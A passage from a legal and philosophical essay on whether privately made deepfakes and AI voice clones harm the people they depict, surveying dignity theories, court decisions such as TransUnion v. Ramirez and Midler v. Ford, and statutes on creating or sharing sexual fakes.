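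Post and Rothman would separate four interests that lawyers group under the right of publicity, and would balance each one separately against free speech. The four are interests in a performance, in the commercial value of an identity, in the autonomy of one's personality and in dignity. The interest in performance does not cover ordinary life, even when somebody records it, so it does not protect the person in the holiday photo in case A. The interest in commercial value can protect unknown people, such as the users whose names and pictures Facebook used to advertise to their friends, but it does not extend to uses outside advertising and marketing. The person in case A and the acquaintance in case B would therefore both have to rely on autonomy or dignity.

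Goodyear thinks that deepfakes injure dignity through loss of control, damage to reputation and shame, and that these injuries come mainly from dissemination. Creating a fake can reduce someone's control over their image, but Goodyear considers private consumption less harmful and doesn't address the arguments for banning creation. The view that private consumption is less harmful depends partly on which injuries are counted, since damage to reputation requires an audience and shame requires awareness. Someone's equal standing can be injured without either, so a fake that nobody shares might be less acceptable under an account of dignity that gave equal standing more weight.

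Goodyear's remedy borrows from the property view. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Courts disagree about whether the right of publicity counts as intellectual property. If they classed it that way, platforms would have to remove fakes on notice or risk liability. Goodyear would also drop the right's commercial-use requirement so that ordinary victims could sue.

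### Why a label does not help

Many laws against sexual deepfakes use terms of deception such as "digital forgeries". Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, argues that this wording is misleading, because a typical law covers images that reasonable viewers can easily tell apart from real recordings. A disclaimer is also usually no defence under these laws. If falsehood were the problem, a clear label would solve it, as it normally does in defamation.

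Sobel concludes that these laws target certain outrageous depictions in themselves, and thinks they are right to do so, because pornographic fakes cause harm whether or not anyone believes them. A deepfake depicts an event without recording it, so the reasons for suppressing a secret recording, such as the private facts it reveals, do not automatically justify suppressing a fake. The law professor Jacob Noti-Victor, who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the result as a ban on offensive appropriation. It covers only realistic sexual uses of someone's appearance, not uses of their name alone.

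Noti-Victor's main example is a written fantasy. American courts generally protect people who write sexual fantasies about real individuals, however disturbing the text, and a labelled deepfake is similar because it doesn't claim to record a real event either. Realism may justify treating the deepfake differently. That would be a legal counterpart to the view that an image wrongs someone more the closer it comes to standing in for their body.

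Outrage is an unreliable measure of dignity, however, because it depends on what a community finds shameful. In a community hostile to gay people, a fake of two men holding hands might cause more outrage than a sexual fake of a man and a woman. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Keren-Paz (2025) sees a similar problem in defamation, where a court may have to accept that being thought gay lowers a person's reputation. Keren-Paz prefers to ask whether the subject matter is private. If someone's intimate life is private, so is every claim about it, true or false, and the victim does not have to prove whether a claim is true.

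Keren-Paz would also impose liability for distributing openly fake sexual images. These mostly target women, often female politicians, and can drive women out of public life even if no voter believes them. Labeling the images as fake does not prevent this injury to equal standing, but the injury happens because people share them.

### Does injured dignity leave someone worse off?

Sobel and Keren-Paz explain why labelled images can injure people, but both concentrate on distribution. To show that an unseen image harms the person in it, a defender of dignity needs a further argument:

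1. People have an interest in being treated with the respect owed to a person.
2. Making a sexual image of someone without their consent fails to treat them with that respect.
3. Failing to treat someone with that respect sets back their interest in it, even if nobody ever finds out.

If all of this is true, the maker in case B harms the acquaintance.

Most people would agree that we have some interest in being respected, because so much of ordinary life depends on it. But an interest in dignity is hard to assess if nobody can say what dignity is. The philosopher Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept". Henry (2011), in *The Jurisprudence of Dignity*, found that US Supreme Court justices use the word for five related ideas, including equality, liberty and collective virtue. These ideas can conflict. For example, someone who sells sexual images of themselves is exercising their liberty,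 but a judge concerned with collective virtue might say that doing so degrades everyone.

Other writers find the same problem in private law. Abraham and White (2019), in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*, argue that courts have used "dignity" as little more than a label because the common law develops one tort at a time. Gregory Keating, who reviewed their article, also for Jotwell, reports their historical explanation that constitutional protection for speech halted the growth of these torts after *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019) replies that some of these claims survived by moving into laws against discrimination by businesses open to the public.

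Vagueness would be a serious objection to a statute that simply banned affronts to dignity, because nobody could tell in advance what it covered. It is a weaker objection to an argument that uses "dignity" in one stated sense. For case B, that sense has to be equal standing, because the acquaintance keeps everyone else's esteem and the same practical control over how they appear.

An appeal to dignity will not persuade anyone who sees a private fake image as harmless fantasy, because calling the image disrespectful already assumes that its maker needed consent or lacked the authority to make it.

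The claim that secret disrespect sets back an interest faces a more serious objection. If the interest is in having equal standing, the maker does not set it back, since the acquaintance has the same standing afterwards. If the interest is in being treated as an equal, any failure to treat someone that way sets it back by definition. But the same could be said of trespass, because landowners also have an interest in others respecting their rights. Every wrong would then be a harm, and calling the image harmful would add nothing to calling it wrong.

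Defenders can reply that only some wrongs deny a person's standing. Keating discusses *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, in which a white employee snatched a plate from a Black guest's hand while turning him away. The contact was physically trivial, but it was serious because it conveyed that the guest was inferior. Someone who crosses a field at night conveys no such message about its owner. If only degrading acts injure dignity, then trespass can remain a bare wrong.

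This distinguishes the two ideas but does not show that secret degradation leaves anyone worse off. The guest in *Fisher* knew what had happened and had to live with it. The hotel guests in the manager's notebook have the same holidays and the same friends as they would have had otherwise. Only someone who already agrees with Nagel that an undiscovered betrayal is a misfortune will think their lives went worse because of the notebook, and dignity gives no independent reason to agree with him.

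Dignity may still explain why some wrongs that cause no harm are graver than others, because the gravest treat a person as a thing to be used. A sexual deepfake that is kept private may also treat the person it depicts this way, even though nobody touches them.

### Satire, biography and caricature

A right to dignity might also forbid much legitimate expression. Caricaturists try to lower people's opinion of their subjects, and biographers present people in ways they would never choose. An unlimited right to esteem, or to control over how one is presented, would therefore forbid both kinds of work. It would also protect the powerful most, since they have the most to lose from ridicule.

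The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a crude sexual parody of the minister Jerry Falwell, and a jury had awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Court unanimously overturned the award, partly because "outrageous" was too subjective a standard for debate about public figures. That reasoning is a problem for Sobel's account, since a labelled sexual fake of a politician is also outrageous and deceives nobody. Sobel accepts the difficulty and warns that courts will have to decide openly how far a law may ban expression for being outrageous.

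Equal standing gives a narrower rule. A cartoon of a minister drowning in unpaid bills criticises what the minister does in office, and a biography that reveals an affair reports what its subject did. Both can be cruel or unfair, but they treat their subjects as responsible for their own actions. A realistic sexual fake of the same minister usually makes no point about the minister's conduct and uses the minister's body to humiliate. Kirkpatrick's exemption for artistic depiction gives similar results, but it depends on how the picture was made.

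The rule still leaves some hard cases, because satirists have long used sexual imagery to attack hypocrisy. A crude drawing of a politician in bed with an oil company makes an obvious political point. A photorealistic version would make the same point, but it might also circulate for years among people with no interest in the politics. It seems reasonable to allow the drawing and ask for a better justification for the realistic version, but that is a judgement about likely effects as well as about respect.

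### Dignity in cases A and B

Training on the holiday photo in case A does little to violate the person's dignity in any of these senses. The developer doesn't rank the person below anyone else, as the hotel manager does, or use the photo to say anything about them, and nobody thinks less of them. This is true even if, as someone might object, the developer handles a face as raw material, since the crawler copies pictures of people by the same process as pictures of chairs. The person could lose control in the ordinary sense only if the dataset were public, as happened to the two small boys in Perth.

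In case B, the maker may well deny the acquaintance's equal standing. Even if nobody else sees the image, the acquaintance might also lose the maker's respect, but only if making the image produces contempt that the maker did not already feel.

Keren-Paz would not make the maker liable for creating a sexual fake for private use, but sees much to support liability if the subject learns that it exists, even if nobody distributed it. This distinction makes more sense if tort law exists mainly to compensate people for harm, and if the harm begins when the subject discovers the image, even though the wrong dates from its making and the maker does nothing new at the time of discovery.

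## What the law requires before it recognises a victim

Keren-Paz sees a case for making the creator of a private fake liable once the person it depicts learns that it exists. In disputes over credit files and ordinary photographs, courts have faced the similar question of whether someone can be a victim if nothing has been published. Two well-known decisions point in opposite directions.

### The file that nobody sent

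TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sells reports on consumers to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it added a service that compared consumers' first and last names, and nothing else, with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service flagged thousands of law-abiding people. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, the salesman turned him away for being on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name.

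Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. Both sides agreed that over about seven months TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to possible creditors. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but nobody had shown that it reached a third party. A jury awarded everyone about $7,300 each, which an appeal court later reduced. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 had standing, the right to sue in federal court, over the inaccurate files.

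The majority held that a claimant in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. Harms that cost no money can qualify if they closely resemble harms that American courts have traditionally let people sue over. Sending out a misleading report, for example, resembles defamation. The majority compared an alert that stays in the company's database to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer, which "does not harm anyone, no matter how insulting the letter is".

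The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk, since it could have sent out their files at any time. The majority gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she has no claim for damages. A serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but a risk that never materialises does not by itself justify compensation. The majority added that many of the 6,332 would not have known they were injured until they received compensation.

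On this reasoning, the image in case B is like a letter kept in a drawer. But the result depends on which older wrong a court uses for comparison. The majority compared the files to defamation, which requires an audience. It also listed intrusion on someone's seclusion among the traditional harms, which a person can commit by spying on someone without telling anybody. A court that saw a private fake as a kind of spying might therefore allow a claim, though the comparison is difficult because the maker has not entered or observed any private place.

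In a dissent joined by three other justices, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that courts had for centuries let people sue over a violation of their own rights without proof of damage, as landowners can over a trespass. He cited an 1813 patent case in which the defendant argued that merely making a machine could not be an offence because it did no actual damage. Justice Joseph Story rejected the argument because "[e]very violation of a right imports some damage". If Congress gave people a right not to appear in sexual fakes, the dissenters would presumably let the acquaintance sue merely because someone had made one. But Story's principle counts every violation as damage, so it doesn't help decide whether the acquaintance's life has gone worse.

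The ruling binds federal courts only. State courts can hear claims without proof of loss if their own law allows it, as the Illinois Supreme Court did for the boy whose thumbprint an amusement park had collected.

### The photograph that nobody published

In 1997 a photographer took two pictures of a newborn boy in the sterile unit of a private clinic in Greece, which only doctors and nurses were supposed to enter. When the clinic offered the pictures to his parents, they complained that nobody had asked their permission. They demanded the negatives, but the clinic refused. Greek courts dismissed their claim for damages, partly because a day-old baby was not developed enough to perceive an infringement of its rights. Sceptics about unfelt harm rely on a similar experience requirement.

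In *Reklos and Davourlis v Greece* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Greece had failed to protect the boy's private life, though it accepted that the pictures were unpublished and in no way degrading. The court reasoned that a person's image is one of the chief attributes of their personality, and that the right to control it includes a right to object when somebody else records, keeps or reproduces it. In circumstances like these, a photographer needs consent when taking the picture, not just before publishing it.

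The parents had argued that if protection depended on noticing an interference, people who could not notice one, especially disabled children, might lose that protection. The court expressly declined to decide that question. Its €8,000 award does not settle it either, because the money went to the parents, who knew about the pictures, and also covered a separate breach of their right to a fair hearing. *Reklos* establishes that a violation does not require publication, but leaves open whether it requires awareness.

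*Reklos* would only partly help the acquaintance in case B. The judges thought it important that the photographer could later use the negatives against the family's wishes, and case B rules out any later use. They also had no reason to consider whether the right covers an invented image. A fake made from a real photo does reproduce the person's face, so a court could extend the principle to cover it.

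The decision gives less support to the person in case A. The judges stressed that the baby had not, even accidentally, exposed himself to being photographed during an activity that others were likely to record in public. Someone who posts a holiday photo on a blog has published it themselves, though they may still object to a new use of it.

### Damages for children who did not know

An American case about altered images fell between these two positions. Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, altered photographs of two real children into images that federal law prohibits. He used them in court in 2004, as an expert witness, to argue that defendants might be unable to tell such images from real ones. The children's families found out and sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio noted in *Doe et al v. Boland* (2011) that both sides agreed neither child knew about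 the images.

Boland argued that without such knowledge the children had suffered no injury. In *Jane Doe, et al v. Dean Boland*, a federal appeals court upheld an award of $150,000 to each child (Sutton, 2012). The statute presumes, without proof, that any child victim of certain crimes has lost at least that much. Sutton, who wrote the court's opinion, reasoned that the children became victims at "the moment Boland created the morphed images". He held that this was so even though Boland had never shown the images outside a courtroom, because the fear that they existed could haunt the children later.

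Sutton relied on a different act when explaining why the children could sue in federal court. Boland had shared the images with defence lawyers and court staff and displayed them in the courtroom, which invaded the children's interest in their reputations. If he had kept them on a computer at home, the award might not have survived *TransUnion*, decided nine years later. Sutton's decision is therefore weak support for letting someone sue in federal court over an image that only its maker has seen.

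Sutton explained that Congress set the $150,000 minimum to spare victims a hearing about their suffering that might make it worse. The amount is therefore not an estimate of how much the children lost. The reasoning also relies on the special protection that American law gives children, so a court could not simply apply it to adults.

### Which act triggers each statute

Legislatures have made different choices about which act makes somebody a victim. The table covers laws and proposals on synthetic images of adults. The last column shows whether each would apply to case B if someone could prove what happened.

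| Law or proposal | Act that triggers it | Must anyone prove harm or a purpose? | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 (criminal) | Knowingly publishing a sexual fake, or threatening to | Yes, for a fake of an adult: the publisher meant to cause harm, or publication caused it | No |
| Australia, federal law of 2024 (criminal) | Sending sexual material of an adult, real or synthetic, by phone or internet without consent | No, but the sender must know of the lack of consent or be reckless about it | No |
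| NO FAKES bill, US, 2025 version (civil) | Making an unauthorised replica of someone's face or voice public, or supplying a tool designed mainly for that | No, but liability depends on knowledge | No |
| Denmark, government proposal of 2025 (civil) | Sharing a realistic imitation of someone's appearance or voice with the public without consent | No | No |
| DEFIANCE bill, US (civil) | Disclosing a sexual fake, soliciting and receiving one, or making or possessing one in order to disclose it | No, but the person sued must know of the lack of consent or recklessly disregard it | No |
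| DEFIANCE bill, making alone | Making a sexual fake | Yes: the maker knew of harm or likely harm, or recklessly disregarded it | Probably not |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (criminal) | Creating an intimate fake, or asking for one | No | Yes |
| South Korea, 2024 amendment (criminal) | Making a sexual fake, or possessing, buying, storing or viewing one | No | Yes |

The Take It Down Act comes closest of these to the everyday idea of harm, since prosecutors can prove their case by showing that publication damaged someone's mental health, finances or reputation. AlgeriaTech reports maximum sentences of two years for publishing images of adults and 18 months for threatening to publish fakes of them. Because a threat is enough, someone can be a victim even if nobody publishes anything. This would protect some of the people in the Australian interviews who were distressed because they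 didn't know what the maker of a fake would do next.

Australia's federal law punishes the sender, with a higher maximum sentence if the sender also made or altered the material. Making an image and keeping it is not a federal offence, although Victoria has criminalised creation. Denmark's proposal and the NO FAKES bill cover far more than sexual images, including ordinary imitations of voices, which may be one reason they cover only publication. A law against privately making any realistic image of anyone would make it a crime to create a picture of a friend in a new jacket.

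The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) would let people sue for $150,000, or for $250,000 if the conduct was linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence. Judges could order the defendant to delete the image, which is the remedy that best fits an image nobody has seen. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, amid what Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) calls a widening uproar over images on X. According to the Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*, the bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee six months later.

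The DEFIANCE bill treats making an image as less serious than spreading it. Under its opening findings, people are "profoundly harmed" by fakes that are disclosed, obtained, or made in order to be disclosed. The findings do not mention fakes that the maker intends to keep private. For those, the person depicted would have to show that the maker knew of, or recklessly disregarded, harm or likely harm. In case B no harm is likely by stipulation, unless being depicted is itself the harm.

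Even if that provision became law, claimants would still have to satisfy *TransUnion*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress can recognise existing harms but cannot create an injury simply by passing a statute. Someone who finds an unshared fake on a former partner's laptop would probably have to argue that the shock of finding it was a concrete harm. The majority left that argument open when it noted that the 6,332 class members had offered no evidence of an emotional injury from the risk.

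South Korea went furthest, after a wave of cases in 2024 involving fakes of students and teachers. Its amendment dropped the requirement that the maker intend to distribute the image and raised the maximum sentence for making one to seven years. It also introduced a sentence of up to three years for possessing, buying, storing or watching one. In Brigham and colleagues' survey, American respondents condemned seeking out a video someone else had made far less often than making one. Viewers add to the audience of an existing fake, which is a reason to restrict viewing, but that reason does not apply to the single viewer in case B.

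### England's two answers

England and Wales received two official answers to the question about creation within three years. The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform, reviewed the offences on intimate images at a time when sharing a sexual deepfake was not specifically a crime. Its report, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), recommended a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive. It proposed heavier penalties for people who acted for sexual gratification or to humiliate, and for those who threatened to share an image, even if the image did not exist.

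The Law Commission's proposals on intimate image abuse would have made it a crime to share a deepfake but not to make one. Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, sets out the Commission's reasons. The Commission accepted that making a fake violates the subject's sexual autonomy but thought the harm was not serious enough for criminal law until someone shared the image. It reasoned that a person who does not know about a fake suffers little or no harm, so punishing the maker would interfere too much with freedom of expression. It also thought the offence would be hard to enforce.

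The Commission reasoned differently about real photographs. It thought that secretly taking an intimate picture violates someone's privacy more tangibly, and violates their autonomy whether or not they find out. It therefore accepted that a person can be a victim without knowing it, but only if the picture is a real photograph. In effect, it agreed with the critic of Benn who distinguishes hidden-camera pictures from fakes for the same reason.

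Allen finds the position inconsistent because the Commission also recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm in any intimate image case. Allen takes this to mean that the wrong lies in the act itself, so an act that violates autonomy should be a crime even if its victim is unaware of it. But a legislature can ban something because it usually causes harm without making prosecutors prove harm every time. Speeding, for example, is illegal because it is dangerous, but prosecutors don't have to show that a particular driver hurt anyone. The Commission could consistently think that sharing is usually harmful enough to ban, that making is not, and that neither judgment should depend on medical evidence about one victim.

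Allen's other arguments are stronger. Anyone who makes a fake exposes its subject to the risk of a leak, and the maker alone is responsible for that risk. Allen also points out that English law already punishes people for making indecent images of children, even if they never share them. The Commission itself reported that a website for generating nude images from ordinary photos of women had received 38 million visits in the first eight months of 2021, so making such images in private was hardly rare.

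Parliament criminalised sharing in 2023 and then went beyond the Commission's advice. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent, and a separate offence to ask for one. The government had not yet brought the section into force when users of Grok began generating sexualised edits of real people. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the timing of commencement to that controversy. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told the chair of the Commons justice committee on 15 January that the regulations were signed, and the offences took effect on 6 February 2026.

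Neither offence requires harm, a sexual motive or any intention to share. The request offence is complete when someone makes the request, even if nobody produces the image, and regardless of where the person asked is. Someone who asks a stranger online for a fake of a colleague and gets no reply has therefore still committed an offence against the colleague. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes harm as starting at the request. That description is odd, because an ignored message may have no effect on the colleague. The rule is easier to defend as a way to punish an attempted wrong or to discourage a market in such images.

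The definition of the image settles some of the philosophers' hard cases. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person and appear to show them in an intimate state. This excludes a crude sketch, an explicit diary entry and a fake of a colleague eating an apple. The definition does not mention software, so the painter who spends three months on a sexual picture of an acquaintance could commit the offence if the result would pass for a photograph. Parliament in effect tests for realism, however the image was made, whereas Kirkpatrick's distinction between depiction and simulation depends partly on method. Retouching a genuine intimate photo is not an offence under this section unless the edit adds an intimate detail or a person that the original did not show.

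### Speech, policing and private life

Objections to creation offences concern free expression, enforcement and privacy, and some are much stronger than others when the image is private. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the state may not punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home. It later allowed an exception for sexual images of children. Sutton relied partly on that exception in rejecting Boland's free speech defence, but noted that New Hampshire's highest court had overturned a ban on possessing similar altered images because no child had taken part in making them. Since judges have disagreed even about altered images of children, an American law against privately making fakes of adults would face a challenge.

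The usual reason to protect expression is that it lets people communicate, and the image in case B communicates nothing. A stronger argument for the maker is freedom of thought, which people also use to defend sexual fantasy. But a creation offence still leaves the maker free to imagine anything, though not to make the image. The British offences also allow a defence of reasonable excuse. Ministers must review that defence and report within two years of the offences taking effect. Their report should show whether it adequately protects journalists, artists and researchers.

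Allen adds that the subjects of these images have expressive rights too. People who fear that someone will turn their pictures into sexual images may stop posting them, as several of the Australian victims did. An image that nobody discovers cannot cause its subject to stop posting. But people's beliefs about what others are free to do also affect their behaviour, so a ban on making fakes might reassure people who don't suspect anyone in particular. Nobody has yet shown that the British law has this effect.

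Enforcement is a more serious problem. The police are unlikely to learn of an image that its maker never shows to anyone, so the offence will mostly catch makers whose images came to light some other way. Allen replies that a creation offence at least gives victims an option and sets a standard. The offence also lets prosecutors act when a victim can prove that a former partner made an image but not that the partner posted it. DLA Piper doubts that the law will reach anonymous makers, a difficulty that also affects laws against sharing.

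The time limit on the British offence weakens it for people who are slow to discover a fake. Prosecutors must bring a charge within three years of the fake being made and within six months of receiving enough evidence, so someone who discovers a four-year-old fake is too late, at least for this offence. The DEFIANCE bill would instead allow a claim for ten years from the date the person reasonably discovers the violation, or from their eighteenth birthday if that is later.

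The privacy objection is that police can investigate the private making of sexual fakes only by searching phones and computers for a record of someone's sexual imagination. They might also find private fakes while investigating something else, and charge whoever they already wanted to charge. Supporters can reply that laws against voyeurism already require such searches. The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, who want creating and soliciting sexual fakes to be crimes, call the practice a new form of voyeurism. Both involve using another person sexually without permission, usually in secret, but the voyeur observes the person's actual private life. People who accept the comparison therefore need to believe that the unwanted sexual use is wrong even without that intrusion, which is the point on which Benn and the sceptics disagree.

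The risk of leaks is a reason to ban creation that doesn't depend on settling that disagreement. In the earlier example of 1,000 secret files, about 183 leaked within ten years, and nobody could tell beforehand which ones would. A legislature could reasonably ban all 1,000 to protect the people depicted in those 183, especially since the ban burdens the makers little. But this argument gives no reason to fault the maker in case B, whose image can't leak. It also suggests moderate penalties, and the British offences carry at most a fine or a short prison term (six months under the original limit for minor offences).

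### Legal victims and moral harm

A person can be a victim in law without having been harmed. Governments prosecute crimes on behalf of the public, so they can start a case without an injured person if the law has been broken. The British Act explicitly protects the acquaintance in case B as the person who did not consent, however the image affected their life. The Act is compatible with Kirkpatrick's view that the maker commits a bare wrong, with the view that unseen images do harm, and with the view that creating them is harmless but too risky to allow.

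Losing in court also doesn't prove that someone was unharmed. The majority in *TransUnion* was deciding which disputes federal judges may hear, though it wrote as if it were settling what hurts people, and it defended its rule mainly as a limit on the power of Congress and the courts. The jury had found that the company willfully broke its duties to all 8,185 class members. The four dissenters would have let all of them sue, without claiming that each was worse off.

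Statutes provide some information about harm when legislators have gathered evidence. The Law Commission received 354 written responses, including some from victim support groups, and reached its conclusion about unaware victims after a long inquiry. But much of what respondents could contribute on that point was moral judgement, like the judgements in the surveys. Treating the resulting law as further evidence for that judgement would count the same opinion twice.

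The change in English law shows that the law's recognition of a victim can depend on something other than harm. Someone who made a private sexual fake of an acquaintance on 5 February 2026 did not commit the new offence, but someone who made an identical one a day later did. The acquaintance's rights changed overnight, though any effect of the image on their life would have been the same on either day.

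## Imitated voices and imitated styles

The narrator in case C resembles a particular voice actor, though it is labeled as synthetic. Unlike the private image in case B, it has customers and listeners. The actor's remaining grounds for complaint depend partly on how closely a voice is tied to one person.

### How a voice identifies someone

The size and shape of a speaker's throat, mouth and vocal folds set the pitch and tone of the voice, while accent, pace and emphasis come mostly from habit. Listeners combine these cues so quickly that they recognize a friend on the phone within a few words. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Noonan (1988) used that example to argue that a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face.

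With practice, a good impressionist can pick up someone's habits and bring their own pitch and tone closer to that person's. Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician, perfected an imitation of the singer Tom Waits over ten years of performing Waits's songs with his band. An impressionist also has to perform each new sentence in the imitated voice, and can refuse the job or ask for more money.

Software can learn a person's voice from recordings alone, then read any text aloud in that voice, for any customer, at almost no cost per sentence. A co-founder of Lovo, which the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued, told customers that they could make a cloned voice say anything they wanted. The actors estimated that the clone of Lehrman's voice could have appeared in hundreds of thousands of projects.

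An impression also contains a second person's real voice, and a clone normally doesn't. That difference has mattered in court.

### Two singers who refused

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted the original singers of 1970s hits to perform them in a series of Ford commercials. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he heard the job was a commercial. The agency had a licence to use the song it wanted Midler to sing, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Friends of Hedwig's who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing.

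The trial judge compared the agency to "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice. The appeals court disagreed about the law. Noonan reasoned that the agency would hardly have asked Midler to sing, or coached an imitator so carefully, if her voice had been worth nothing to it. California's statute on names and likenesses did not help her because the commercial used Hedwig's voice, but the court allowed her to sue under judge-made law. She eventually won $400,000, according to *J385*, the University of Oregon's course notes on communication law.

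Noonan limited the ruling to cases where a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice is deliberately imitated to sell a product. He expressly declined to say that every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. Few voice actors are widely known, so the actor in case C would struggle to meet this test even if the company had copied the voice on purpose.

Waits had said publicly for years that musicians shouldn't do commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay's advertising agency wanted to model a radio advertisement for corn chips on one of his songs. Carter got the job despite a warning from the musical director that he sounded too much like Waits. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer and told Frito-Lay about the legal risk, but still recommended Carter's version. More than 250 stations broadcast it, and Waits heard it while a guest on a Los Angeles radio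 show.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Boochever 1992), the court upheld most of the jury's award, including $2 million to punish the companies for knowingly disregarding Waits's rights. The trial judge had told the jurors that people familiar with Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing in the advertisement, and that being reminded of him was not enough. A label that made listeners aware a voice was synthetic would therefore defeat a claim of this kind, since they wouldn't believe that the singer had performed.

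### Clones in court

By their account, people working for Lovo contacted Lehrman and Sage about small freelance jobs through an online marketplace in 2019 and 2020 without naming the company. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for internal use, and Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that the buyer promised to use only for research. In July 2023 they heard a podcast narrated in part by a voice just like Lehrman's. They discovered that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

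Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, had to assume these allegations were true when he decided which claims could continue. He observed that an actor's voice both identifies the actor and is the service the actor sells. Trademark law protects signs that identify a product's source. Because the actors' voices functioned mainly as the product itself, he dismissed their claim that the clones falsely implied a connection with them.

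Copyright gave the actors little help. It protects a particular recording, and the American statute lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one. Sage could continue with a claim over a clip of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim about training because the complaint never explained what training is, but he let the actors try again.

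The actors' main surviving claim relies on the New York statute that grew out of the *Roberson* dispute over flour posters. It now forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that it had not used the actors' identities because it used invented names. Oetken replied that this would create a huge loophole, because the company had allegedly copied their voices in full. The statute does not require deception, so the label in case C would not be a defence.

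Lovo's bankruptcy has halted the actors' case, so they may never get a verdict. The company's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) shows that it filed under Chapter 7, the part of American bankruptcy law for liquidating a company. Bloomberg Law reports that it listed assets of $245,224, so even a victory might now be worth little.

A voice actor known as Yin had more success in China. According to WIPO's summary of the Beijing Internet Court's April 2024 judgment, Yin made a recording for one company, which gave it to a second. The second company built software that could read any text in Yin's voice, and a third sold that software as part of its own product. Yin found out by hearing the voice in other people's short videos. The court held that people's rights in their voices extend to a synthetic voice if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can link it to them by its timbre, intonation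 and pronunciation.

The first two companies had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan. The third had to apologise but not pay, because it had bought the software at a reasonable price and had good reason to think it was authorised. The National Law Review reports that China's Supreme People's Court designated the ruling a "typical" case, a label it gives to judgments it wants other courts to notice.

A court in Chengdu reached the opposite result in December 2024, in a dispute over a synthetic voice called "Meng Shuai". According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, the claimant worked regularly in advertising, audiobooks and corporate videos but was not well known to the public. If the general public had to recognise a voice, most working actors would have no protection. The Beijing test suits them better because it also counts recognition by people in the relevant field, such as the producers who hire them.

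Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in 2024. It protects any sound that people can readily identify with a particular person, whether the sound contains that person's actual voice or a simulation. This removes the obstacle that Midler met in California's statute. The Act also applies to companies that supply software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of people's voices or likenesses.

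David Greene's suit against Google is the closest test of mere resemblance. Greene is a former host at NPR, the American public radio network. Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into a podcast with two synthetic presenters, and in his *Complaint* (2026) Greene accuses Google of using his voice without permission to develop the product. He says that the default male presenter has his tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that he learned of the resemblance from journalists and users. Google denies the accusation and says that the voice is based on a paid actor, according to the OECD's *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft* (2026).

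Google tried to move the suit to federal court, arguing that Greene's real complaint was that it had copied his broadcasts, which would make this a copyright case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), rejected that argument on 23 July and returned the case to state court. Judge Charles Breyer read the complaint as concerning the voice NotebookLM produces, regardless of how Google made it. He also rejected Google's argument that *Midler* applied only to human mimics, saying that it concerned vocal imitation in general.

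No court has yet decided whether the presenter sounds enough like Greene. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this would be a key question. Other key questions are whether ordinary listeners would recognise Greene and whether the resemblance harms him.

Some legal claims do not depend on whether an AI product sounds like the claimant. In May 2026 a group of journalists and podcasters sued the chip company Nvidia under the Illinois biometric law. They allege that Nvidia built its voice products by taking voiceprints, which are numerical records of how someone sounds, from public recordings (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims*, 2026). Nvidia could try the defence that worked for Facebook, which won against a non-user because the numbers it derived from his face could not identify him.

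### What the actor in case C can lose

The actor can lose work to the synthetic narrator, but clients may choose it because it is cheap rather than because of how it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the actor loses twenty jobs to it in a year, and that in eighteen of them the client would have accepted any competent synthetic voice. The resemblance caused the loss of only the other two, where the client wanted this particular sound.

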